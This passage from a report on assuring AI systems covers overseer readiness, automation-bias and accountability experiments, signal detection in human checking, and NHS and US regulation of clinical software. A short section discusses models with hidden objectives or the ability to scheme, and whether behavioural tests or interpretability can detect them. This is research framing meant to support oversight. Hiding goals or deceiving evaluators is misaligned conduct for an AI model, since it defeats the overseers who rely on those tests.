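|---|---|---|
| The duty controller, Maria Lund, receives every warning on her shift | Test warnings at random times, with her acknowledgement of each | Nobody watches her screen while she takes a break |
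| She understands the warnings | She correctly explains 20 examples, including false alarms | An update has since changed the scale for severity |
| She has time to act | Timings from photograph to stopped train, set against the gap between trains | Trains run closer together in the rush hour |
| She can stop trains | Written authority to act without a manager's consent, and a working control at her desk | Managers criticise unnecessary stops, so she phones one first |
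| She has stopped a train in a drill | An outside observer's record of unannounced drills, including failures | Every drill took place on a quiet night |

Whether Lund would have time to stop a train can be worked out in advance. Suppose the software takes two minutes to analyse the photographs, Lund takes three to check a warning and two to reach the driver, and the train takes one to stop, which makes eight minutes in total. If trains run ten minutes apart, she has two minutes to spare. In the rush hour they run six minutes apart, so the next train would pass over the crack before she could stop it. More training would do little to shorten the eight minutes, and a more accurate tool would not shorten them at all.

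The company could let the software turn the signal red by itself, so that Lund's reaction time no longer mattered. The company would then need evidence that whoever restarts the trains inspects the rail first and can resist pressure to reopen the line.

Drills have statistical limits, just as technical tests do. Ten successes in ten drills would not be conclusive, because a control room that succeeds only 74% of the time would achieve that about once in twenty attempts. To show a success rate of at least 95% with the same confidence, the company would need 59 successes in a row. Few railways will stop that many trains for practice, so the company would have to combine drills with other evidence, such as Lund's handling of ordinary faults.

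If she leaves, the company can't simply put her replacement's name in the table. The replacement may have the same authority on the first day, but no record of understanding a warning or stopping a train.

### When the system outgrows its approval

Every part of this case could be sound when the company approves the tool and wrong a year later. Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI* describes how a system can keep its approval and paperwork while its role changes in practice. Staff may start to defer to a tool that was supposed to advise them, or a manager may start ranking documents with a program meant to summarise them. Erpenbach gives no figures on how often this happens, but it can happen even when everyone follows the approved procedures.

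Suppose the railway approved its tool to supplement fortnightly inspections on foot. The line develops 50 dangerous cracks a year, and the tool misses 2% of them, or one a year. Inspectors find 80% of the cracks that the tool misses, so about one crack every five years goes undetected. After a good first year, a manager ends the inspections to save money. The software is the same and its test results are still correct, but one crack a year now goes undetected, five times as many as before.

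Erpenbach's remedy is a "functional continuity review", in which a board periodically confirms that the system still influences the same decision and carries the same risk as when the board approved it. The railway could go further and write the conditions into the approval, which would cover one version of the software, on one line, with trains at least ten minutes apart and an inspection on foot every fortnight. If any of these changed, the approval would lapse until someone had reviewed whether the tool was still safe enough. The manager could still end the inspections, but doing so would trigger this review.

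Barrett and colleagues wanted similar conditions from DeepMind, which had said that its case would cover the model's immediate successors within four months. They thought this too informal because DeepMind was working to make its models better at planning and at understanding their surroundings, and those abilities could invalidate the case. DeepMind's 2026 framework requires a new assessment before an external release if a later version is materially more capable and the change could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. That rule would apply to a model that had learned to scheme, but not to a case like the railway's, where only the tool's role had changed.

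### What would settle the question

Seth and Sankarapu say they would change their minds if, within two to three years, behavioural tests regularly caught hidden objectives before release, or trials showed that looking inside models was no better than well-designed behavioural tests at telling safe models from deceptive ones. Researchers could study both by giving some models hidden goals and asking evaluators to find them without telling them which models have them. However, planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident.

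They would also reconsider if oversight bodies routinely accepted evidence about a developer's processes as enough to rule out catastrophic risks. This is a weaker test, because an oversight body can accept poor evidence.

Nobody has proposed an equally clear test for organisational evidence, but one is possible for ordinary systems such as the railway's. Researchers could collect several hundred assurance cases and give one group of experts only the technical results. A second group would also receive the rotas, drill records and rules on who can stop the system. Both groups would predict which systems would cause serious incidents over the next two years. If the second group's predictions were no better, companies could reasonably spend less on organisational evidence and more on testing. If they were much better, a regulator would have good reason to refuse a case that lacked organisational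 evidence. Catastrophes are too rare to study this way, so the answer for the most capable models would still depend partly on how far experience from railways and hospitals applies to them.

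## Whether accountability makes people better at checking machines

Maria Lund, the invented railway controller, can show in a drill that she receives warnings and can stop a train. Showing that she would notice a wrong or missing warning is harder. People who want to start by settling responsibility expect her to look more carefully if she knows she will have to explain her decisions. Psychologists began testing that idea in flight simulators in the 1990s.

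### The flight-simulator experiments

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, working with NASA, divided automation bias into two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

Skitka's report *Automation* describes how common both errors were among 80 undergraduates. The students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching gauges and a map and pressing buttons when certain events occurred. Half also had an automated aid that announced the events and gave instructions for responding. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

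Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (about 41%), compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the right answer was on the same screen. They did this even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Overall, however, they responded correctly to more events than students without the aid (89 of 100, against 84).

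Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested accountability directly in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), with students on a similar simulated flight task. Students who had to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not accountable. The researchers attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance. They attributed commission errors partly to students' failure to consider other information and partly to a belief that the aid's judgement was better than theirs.

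The result was less clear for professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots simulated flights with similar traps, and making some of the pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance. The researchers then compared the pilots by how accountable they felt, regardless of group. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), which covers both students and pilots, reports that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

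This evidence does not show that feeling accountable makes pilots check their instruments more, because the feeling was not randomly assigned. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, and a pilot who has just checked everything may be more inclined to report feeling accountable. The evidence also does not show that an airline can produce the feeling by requiring pilots to explain their actions.

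Few other experiments have tested this. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates searched for enemies in a combat simulation, using an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two published experiments, this one and the one by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, and described both as evidence that accountability reduces errors.

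Wilkins added an experiment in which 40 people shared resources with an automated partner in a computer game. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts and scored differently, but they did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. This is the reverse of the pilots' result, where feeling accountable made a difference but being assigned to the accountable group did not. Wilkins also notes that most experiments are short, so nobody knows how long the effects last.

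### Ability and threshold

The number of errors a checker misses depends on both how well they can tell right outputs from wrong ones and how suspicious they have to be before objecting. Signal detection theory separates the two. In 2024, Langer, Baum and Schlicker applied it to the oversight of AI.

Suppose that every output of the invented hospital's scan tool gives a radiologist some degree of suspicion. For correct outputs, suspicion varies around an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. For wrong outputs it varies just as much, but around a higher average. The distance between the two averages, called *d′* ("d-prime"), measures the radiologist's ability. Researchers can't observe suspicion directly, but they can estimate *d′* from what the radiologist does:

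*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The radiologist's hit rate is the share of wrong outputs they reject, and their false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs they reject. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the bell curve.

The table shows four invented radiologists who each check 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong.

| Radiologist | *d′* | Threshold | Wrong outputs caught (of 50) | Correct outputs rejected (of 950) |
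|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works under ordinary conditions | 1.5 | 1.5 | 25 | 63 |
| Fears blame for missed errors | 1.5 | 0.5 | 42 | 293 |
| Fears blame for delays | 1.5 | 2.5 | 8 | 6 |
| Has better information | 2.5 | 1.5 | 42 | 63 |

The radiologist who fears blame for missed errors catches 17 more of them than the one under ordinary conditions, but is no better at telling the machine's right answers from its wrong ones. Each extra catch comes with about 14 needless objections. That could still be worthwhile if a missed bleed is likely to kill someone. However, the hospital could get the same result without threatening anyone, by telling its radiologists to object more readily. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* used only a points system to encourage people to be more or less ready to report a threat in simulated baggage screening.

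Fear of blame can also make people less willing to question a machine's output. For example, if managers notice every delay but almost never learn of a missed bleed, radiologists who fear blame will keep their doubts to themselves.

Rare errors make the problem worse, even for a checker who behaves perfectly sensibly. To keep the total cost as low as possible, a radiologist should object when the suspicion he or she feels is at least *β* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one, where

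*β* = (correct outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (cost of a needless objection ÷ cost of a missed error)

With 950 correct outputs and 50 wrong ones, the first ratio is 19. If a missed error does 19 times as much harm as a needless objection, *β* is 1. A radiologist with a *d′* of 1.5 should then set the threshold at 0.75, which catches 77% of the errors. If the vendor improves the tool so that only 5 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, *β* rises to about 10 and the best threshold to about 2.3, and the radiologist catches only 21% of the errors. The tool makes a tenth as many mistakes, but the number that get past the radiologist falls only from about 11 to 4 per 1,000. An assurance case that assumed the old catch rate would greatly underestimate the number of missed errors, even if the radiologist was as careful as before.

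Accountability probably helped the students because they had a perfect source of information in front of them and often did not look at it. A student who checks the gauges before obeying the aid gets better at judging the aid, because the gauges show whether it is right. A radiologist who looks at a blurred scan for longer may gain very little. On this reading, accountability improves discrimination when people are neglecting better evidence that is available, but can only shift the threshold when that evidence is missing.

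### When having to justify a decision helps

Studies of accountability between people have had similar results. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability usually helped most when people learned of it before making a decision and did not know what their audience wanted to hear. It also helped if the audience was well informed, cared about accuracy and had a legitimate reason to ask. Under those conditions, people try to anticipate objections and so examine their own reasoning.

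People who know what their audience thinks can save effort by adopting its view. Those who have already committed to a position tend to look for arguments to defend it. Lerner and Tetlock (2003) built the findings into a framework for predicting when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it increases it.

Sign-off can easily create conditions in which accountability doesn't improve checking. A radiologist who accepts a tool's finding and only later learns that an auditor wants an explanation will probably defend the decision. If everyone knows that the board paid a lot for the tool and wants it used, the safe choice is to agree with the tool.

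In *Do the Right Thing*, experienced professionals from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always make them emphasise the most accurate information, and could lead them to favour whatever was acceptable to the people they felt accountable to. Appointing a named officer who answers only to the sales director may therefore be worse than appointing none.

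Another of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions is that the audience should care about the process. Someone accountable for the process has to justify how they reached a decision, while someone accountable for the outcome is judged on whether it turned out well. Psychologists long preferred process accountability because it gives people a reason to think carefully and does not punish bad luck. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews the experiments behind this preference and points out their blind spots.

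*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which people judged cases from several cues. People held accountable for their process judged better than those held accountable for outcomes when each cue counted separately, as when income and savings each add to a credit score. They had no such advantage when the meaning of one cue depended on the others, as it often does in medical diagnosis. Having to give reasons helps people apply rules they can state, but some expert judgement does not follow such rules.

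In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, more than a thousand people forecast events over ten months. Forecasters accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those accountable for their process, and the gap grew over time. Those accountable for their process were better at sharing knowledge that made other people more accurate. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable for process alone, and shared knowledge better than those accountable for outcomes alone.

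Unlike forecasters, who find out whether they were right, a person who approves an AI system's outputs may never learn which of them were wrong. If errors are rare, a careless checker can have a spotless record for years. For most checkers, accountability for outcomes will mean very little unless someone looks for the errors they missed.

### People who supervise AI

Modern AI systems are harder to check than a simulated gauge. The broadest evidence on how people work with AI comes from a 2024 paper by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which combined 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. The combination tended to do better than people alone when people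 were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the AI in them was much weaker than today's. Better AI may not make checking easier, because it leaves fewer errors to find and people have less to add.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people used an AI's suggestions to label data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took a little extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI.

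*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on accountability. It reports six experiments with 1,370 participants, including one with 160 service employees, on "AI complacency", defined as intentionally neglecting to check AI output. People with little accountability for monitoring the output became more complacent and more often confirmed false information. Complex tasks and heavy workloads strengthened the effect. Accountability for results weakened the link between complacency and commission errors. Some of the experiments' measures were of people's tendency to make errors or willingness to oversee the AI, so they are only indirect evidence of the errors that employees make over months of real work.

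Simply reminding people that they are responsible for a decision may not make them check a machine's advice more thoroughly. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Participants had to open more detailed screens to verify the dashboard's assessment (BrainFacts, *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*). The researchers warned some participants about the system's possible errors and reminded others that they were responsible for the final decision. Participants who were warned about errors checked more thoroughly, but those who were reminded of their responsibility did not.

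This fits the distinction between ability and threshold fairly well. A warning about errors helps people know where to look, while a reminder of responsibility gives them no new information. In this experiment, the reminder also came without anyone who would question them. Many real sign-off forms contain little more than such a reminder.

### Overseers who override the wrong things

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes. These people also played a game in which they could return or keep money someone had lent them. Then 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources each made 12 choices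 about which of two of these people to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if the person they picked had performed well.

Of the professionals, 460 decided alone and 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 received them from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told these 477 that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

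The professionals were no less likely to follow the generic AI than the fair one, despite the warning. Those who decided without AI somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became discrimination against women with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove discrimination by nationality, because the professionals' own preferences still influenced their choices.

Yet the professionals often went against the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was aversion to the algorithm more than automation bias. The professionals weren't objecting to the right things, so encouraging them to object more would not have made the results fairer.

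Nobody in the experiment had to justify a choice, so it did not test the effect of accountability. The payments gave the professionals a personal stake in the outcome, but this was not enough to make them use the AI well. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether decisions had been correct. Lerner and Tetlock's research suggests that accountability to an employer who cared about profit and not about discrimination would have moved them further towards the employer's view.

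### From students to professionals

Results from students and online volunteers may not apply to a radiologist who could lose a licence. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some support to this concern. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not. All four used experts doing tasks like their own work, while many of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers. The survey suggests that the lack of an incentive to check may explain much of the bias. But experts also know more, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of motivation from that of knowledge.

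*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on a task in which an AI sometimes contradicted a person's first identification of an object. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of cases, and cadets in 3.9%. The cadets did not show a similar advantage in accepting correct advice. Cadets also differ from the public in training, selection and discipline, so the experiment can't show that accountability caused the gap. It also tested only commission errors.

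There is also reason to expect added accountability to help professionals less than students. An airline pilot already answers to an employer, a regulator and passengers, so an interview at the end of a simulated flight may add almost no accountability. This could explain why Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect. If so, their result shows that a little more accountability makes no difference to pilots who already have a lot, but it doesn't show what would happen if they had none.

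Real sanctions differ from laboratory ones in likelihood and timing as well as severity. The students were certain to face an immediate, mild demand to explain themselves, while a doctor faces a small chance of a lawsuit years later, with serious consequences. That threat may encourage careful checking, or extra paperwork and needless second opinions. None of these experiments exposed anyone to the loss of a job or licence, so they can't show which effect is stronger.

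The laboratory results are most useful as evidence about mechanisms. They make it plausible that people will check more if they know beforehand that someone competent will ask how they checked, provided they have something to check against. The results do not provide a percentage that a hospital could use in its assurance case, and they give hardly any support to the idea that personal liability would improve checking.

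### Checklists and tests

A hospital that wants to rely on its radiologists' oversight therefore has to measure it. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two ways of doing so in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*

An auditor might use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has received training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This is cheap and any auditor can do it, but an overseer could meet every item and still miss most errors. The list could also grow without limit to cover the overseer's skills, shift length and much else. Without concrete standards, a company can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

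In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. This measures what the law is supposed to achieve, but it requires people who can run such studies, and the results may not apply in another hospital or after a software update. Langer and colleagues suggest combining tests with checklists, for example by requiring a test when the checklist result is unclear. That would save money, but a clear result can also be wrong, so a regulator might do better to test a random sample of the organisations that pass the checklist.

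Langer and colleagues only sketch the empirical test. One practical version would plant errors in ordinary work, as airport security software does by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

The hospital could slip old scans into the radiologists' normal queue, choosing ones that have confirmed diagnoses and that the tool misread. Real errors are better than invented ones, which may be easier to spot. Some scans should show bleeds that the tool missed and others should be false flags, to test for both omission and commission errors. The radiologists would agree to the tests in advance without knowing when they would take place. Software would keep the old scans out of current patients' records, and the planted cases must not delay urgent ones.

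Suppose the radiologists catch 45 of 60 planted errors, or 75%, and reject 5% of the tool's correct outputs. Their *d′* is about 2.3. With only 60 errors, the true catch rate could plausibly lie between 63% and 84%, so the hospital should not present 75% as exact.

The hospital next announces that a senior colleague will ask the radiologists to explain a random sample of their checks, and repeats the test with new scans. This time they catch 54 of 60 errors, or 90%. If they now reject 17% of correct outputs, their *d′* is about 2.2, so they have become more cautious but no better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. If they still reject only 5%, their *d′* has risen to about 2.9, and the new arrangement has probably made them better at telling the two apart. The hospital could not distinguish these results if it counted only the errors caught.

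The rarity of real errors is the hardest condition to reproduce in a test. If the tool normally makes 3 errors per 1,000 scans, the hospital would need 20,000 scans to include 60 planted errors at the natural rate. Planting them more densely is quicker, but radiologists become more alert when errors are more common. In *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), Spatola reports that people who had come to rely on an AI became worse at detecting even obvious errors. A test during the first week, when everyone is still suspicious of the new tool, would therefore make the arrangement look more effective than it is.

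The test should also record whether each objection led to a corrected report.

Some systems' outputs can't be tested against a known correct answer, such as a confirmed diagnosis. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions and that no system can satisfy all of them at once. A bank could still plant clear cases, such as two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's gender but receive different recommendations. An overseer who accepts both recommendations has missed what nearly every definition would count as discrimination, though this test wouldn't measure how well overseers catch subtler cases.

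Managers will be tempted to use the results to rank individual radiologists. Each radiologist would see perhaps five planted errors, so most of the differences between them would be due to luck. Radiologists who expected to be punished for a miss would also reject anything doubtful during the test, so their results would reflect their fear of punishment.

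## Medicine: whether a named safety officer makes a safety standard work

A hospital that plants old scans in its radiologists' queue needs someone to choose the scans, run the test and act on the results. In England, a hospital's Clinical Safety Officer could take on that sort of work. Two legal standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, require a clinician in this role to review the risks of health software, first at the manufacturer and again at each organisation that uses it. Putting a named person in charge of safety is thus policy across the English health service, and researchers have measured how often organisations follow it.

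### The two standards, step by step

DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, whose staff list hazards, or ways the product could harm a patient. One hazard for the invented head-scan tool would be that it misses a small bleed and the scan waits until morning. The staff estimate how bad the harm could be and how likely it is, add a control such as restricting the tool to certain scanners, and estimate the risk that remains. They record all of this in a hazard log. The manufacturer's Clinical Safety Officer, a clinician with training in digital safety, checks that the hazards and estimates make clinical sense. The manufacturer then produces a safety case and summarises it in a report.

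Under DCB0160, the hospital does the same for its own staff and equipment. The manufacturer cannot know that a particular hospital has one radiologist at night, or who there reads the mailbox that receives the monitor's alarms. The hospital's own officer should check both before the tool goes live and again after an update. Each hospital has to write its own report, although the manufacturer can use one report for all its customers.

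A company cannot satisfy these standards just by building to a specification. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* contrasts safety cases with compliance-based approaches, which assume a product is safe if it follows set technical standards.

The officer is responsible for the clinical review, but overall accountability stays with the organisation's "top management". Both standards have legal force under an Act of 2012, but Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues point out in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025) that no central body monitors compliance. In Bovens's terms, the standards create an actor who must justify the software's safety, but no forum that routinely asks for the justification.

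### What NHS organisations reported

In early 2025, Oskrochi's team sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, asking how many health IT systems each one used and how many of those systems had a safety case report under each standard. Most of the organisations were trusts, which run hospitals and other services. The rest were ambulance trusts and integrated care boards, which plan local care.

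Of the 239 organisations, 204 replied and 178 reported how many systems they had in use, for a combined total of 14,747. A program used by 50 trusts counts as 50 systems, because each trust needs its own assessment.

At the median organisation, 25.6% of systems had both reports, but across all systems combined the share was only 17.3%. The median gives every organisation equal weight, so a board with two systems counts as much as a trust with 600. The combined share is lower because organisations with many systems tended to have both reports for a smaller share of them.

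Among the 143 organisations that answered every question, another 70.1% of systems, or 5,982, had neither report. The researchers reached their headline figure of more than 10,000 unassured systems by assuming that the rest of the 14,747 systems were similar.

Roy-Highley, Oskrochi and colleagues published a follow-up in a BMJ Group journal in August 2026. According to BMJ Group, 70% of systems had no documented assurance and 17% had full assurance. The follow-up analysed the same survey further, so it does not show that compliance stayed flat for a year. Its totals of 14,848 systems and 211 replies differ from the first paper's, probably because seven organisations replied after that paper's cut-off in June 2025.

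The follow-up added that organisations had an average of about one full-time safety officer post, with 1.3 in trusts and 0.4 in integrated care boards.

| Figure | What it measures | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| 14,747 | Systems in use, first paper | 178 organisations |
| 25.6% | Share with both reports at the median organisation | 147 organisations with 9,292 systems |
| 17.3% | Share of all systems with both reports | 1,612 of 9,292 systems |
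| 70.1% | Share of all systems with neither report | 5,982 of 8,536 systems |
| 14,848 | Systems in use, follow-up | A survey with 211 replies |
| About 1 | Full-time officer posts per organisation | 163 organisations |

### Clerical software

Some of the unassured systems may have nothing to do with treating patients. The request, reproduced in Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust's *Clinical Safety of Health IT Systems*, covered any product that provides electronic information for health or social care, even if its purpose was clerical. Oskrochi and colleagues took this definition from the standards. Later NHS guidance describes a narrower group of products, those that influence or support direct care in real time or close to it.

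If half of the 5,982 systems with neither report were clerical and should not have counted, 2,991 of the remaining 5,545 systems, or 54%, would still be unassured. The objection could therefore change the headline figure considerably, but compliance would look respectable only if the objection applied to most of the unassured systems.

Organisations also undercounted their systems. Three trusts reported only three systems each, and one organisation counted only its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient records). The systems they left out are unlikely to have better paperwork than the ones they reported.

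### What the figures can say about AI

The survey did not ask which systems used AI. AI tools might do better than average because they are new, and some organisations assess only new or upgraded systems. One organisation told the researchers that its safety process started only in 2022. AI tools might also do worse, if staff adopt them without telling anyone. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025) write in *The NHS's digital blind spot* that an NHS England letter about AI voice tools, which take notes during consultations, exposed how many clinicians did not know their legal duties.

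The standards matter more for such tools because device regulation may not cover them. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes guidance from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), under which some tools intended only to transcribe or summarise consultations are not medical devices. If one of these tools leaves an allergy out of a summary, the hospital's own safety assessment may have been the only formal opportunity to anticipate the error.

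### Missing documents and harm to patients

Nick Pavard, whose consultancy sells compliance services, objects in *Cutting Through the Noise on DCB0129/0160 Compliance* (2026) that nobody knows whether non-compliance harms patients. Staff may have used an old system for years and know its faults well, so writing a safety case now could be a bureaucratic exercise. A manufacturer may also have a valid report that the hospital never requested or failed to keep.

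Oskrochi and colleagues reply that faults can go unnoticed for years. An error in QRISK2, a heart risk calculator, affected at least 260,000 people between 2009 and 2016. Incompatible systems in the national breast screening programme affected 122,000 women over nine years. These cases show that a long record without complaints is poor evidence of safety, but the standards' supporters also need to show that a safety case would have found the faults, and these cases don't show that.

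Having the documents may not mean the safety work was good either. The researchers did not assess the quality of any safety case, and they know of organisations that lightly edited a template or adopted another organisation's case without adapting it. *How tick-box compliance risks patients' lives* (Mawson, 2026), a comment piece by a clinical safety officer, argues that developers and the organisations that use their products are both prone to this kind of box-ticking. The 17.3% is therefore closer to an upper limit on good safety work than a measure of it, at least among systems the organisations knew about.

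Oskrochi also has a commercial interest, since he sells clinical safety services to digital health companies. This interest matters more for the proposed remedies, which include training more officers, than for the survey's figures, because those come from the NHS organisations themselves.

### Did the role fail, or did nobody try it properly?

Low compliance could mean that safety officers are ineffective, or that hospitals appointed them without giving them time to do the work. The workload suggests that lack of time is a large part of the problem. The average trust reported 107 systems, and 71% of trusts' systems, or about 76 per trust, had neither report. If each assessment took ten working days (an invented figure), 1.3 officers would need more than two and a half years to clear the backlog, even if they had no other duties and no system changed.

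BMJ Group reports that safety officers typically do this work alongside another job, so the average of one post overstates the time available. Twenty-two organisations could not say how much time anyone spent on safety work. Eleven had made it part of a senior leader's role, such as chief nurse. A chief nurse is senior enough to block a purchase but has little time to read a hazard log.

Officers also get little training. They typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of instruction, much of it online, according to Oskrochi and colleagues. They may then have to tell a senior manager during a purchase that the product is not ready. The researchers think this takes clinical experience, an understanding of the technology and confidence, and a short course is unlikely to provide all three.

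Enforcement is even weaker. No one routinely inspects hospitals for compliance with the standards, so a manager with a tight budget can put off the work and expect nothing to happen. One organisation told the researchers that it did not ask suppliers for the manufacturer's report when buying software, because suppliers "should provide this by default". Asking for the report takes almost no work, so lack of staff cannot explain this mistake. Misunderstanding and indifference probably contribute too.

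Thirteen organisations reported full assurance for every system, including one trust with 50 systems. Eight of the thirteen were integrated care boards, which usually have few systems. Full compliance is evidently possible, but these results do not show what a large hospital must do to achieve it.

The survey could help test the explanation based on time, because it collected each organisation's officer hours and number of assured systems. If time is the main obstacle, organisations with more officer hours per system should have assured a larger share of their systems. A strong link would not prove that the hours caused the compliance, since a well-run hospital might both fund officers and keep good records. But if there were no link, it would be hard to keep blaming a shortage of officers.

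The present evidence suggests that most of the NHS never tried the role in the form its supporters have in mind, so it does not show that the role failed. But it also casts doubt on the idea that naming a responsible person will lead hospitals to provide what the role needs. More than a decade of legal duties did not lead them to provide the necessary time, and the managers who were accountable on paper rarely had to explain why.

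### More officers or less duplication

The researchers want the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, to regulate compliance. They also want a formal career path for safety officers. Ben Jeeves, who chairs a council of these officers, said in the Digital Health News article *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* that the gap will remain unless the number of officers and supporting staff grows along with the technology.

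Pavard replies that no published evidence shows that having more officers improves patients' outcomes, and that each new officer takes clinical time away from patients. He would rather cut duplicated work. When a hundred trusts install the same product, their officers each write down much the same training needs and technical requirements.

Oskrochi's team also wants trusts to share assessments, so the two sides partly agree. Sharing would work well for hazards in the product itself, such as the scan tool's poor performance on low-contrast scans. But each trust would still have to work out who reads its alarm mailbox on a Sunday, and a shared template would make it easier for a busy officer to skip that question.

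### How the United States authorises medical AI

American regulation focuses on the product. Before a company can sell most AI devices that diagnose disease or guide treatment, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the device's purpose, test results and instructions for users. Most AI devices use the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually involves clinical trials.

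Britain also regulates medical devices, so the difference is England's extra layer of rules. The FDA does not regulate how doctors practise, and no general federal rule makes each American hospital write a safety case for the AI it installs. But an outside body that can refuse approval examines the American manufacturer's evidence, whereas an English hospital's DCB0160 report may never be read outside the hospital.

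An FDA reviewer might reject the scan tool because the company tested it on too few small bleeds, a gap that a hospital's part-time safety officer could easily overlook. But the FDA's review could miss the scanner update, which happened at one hospital long after any authorisation. The FDA can approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes to an AI device, but such a plan covers changes to the device, not to a hospital's scanner settings.

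### A diagnostic system whose maker accepts liability

An American system called LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, examines photographs of the eyes of people with diabetes and decides whether they have more than mild retinopathy, without a clinician's interpretation. Retinopathy is a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. The FDA authorised the system through the De Novo route in 2018, after a trial with 900 patients in primary care. In the trial, the system detected about 87% of cases and correctly cleared about 90% of patients without the disease.

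Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the system's diagnostic errors when clinics use it as instructed. A family doctor who cannot interpret a retinal photograph is therefore not a liability sink for the software's judgement. The arrangement was feasible partly because the system answers one question about a defined group of patients, which lets an insurer estimate how often it will be wrong.

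A company's acceptance of liability for a diagnosis does not ensure that the patient is treated. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. The system detects 87 and misses 13. If a third of the 87 never see an eye specialist (an invented figure), 29 correctly diagnosed patients go untreated, more than twice as many as the software missed. The company could fairly say that its product worked, but someone at the clinic still has to notice that these patients did not attend. Hospitals are expected to look for this kind of hazard under DCB0160.

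### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing autonomy in a wider task. In January 2026, the state allowed Doctronic to use an AI agent to renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician had already written. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Utah agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract that includes safety and privacy protections.

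State and federal law do not normally let AI handle prescriptions. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived its requirements and that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Utah's contract therefore has to provide much of the assurance that would otherwise come from device authorisation.

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So for every 100 requests, the AI recommended six or seven renewals that physicians disagreed with. How much this matters depends on the drugs. Some disagreements may concern a slightly overdue blood test, and others a dangerous interaction.

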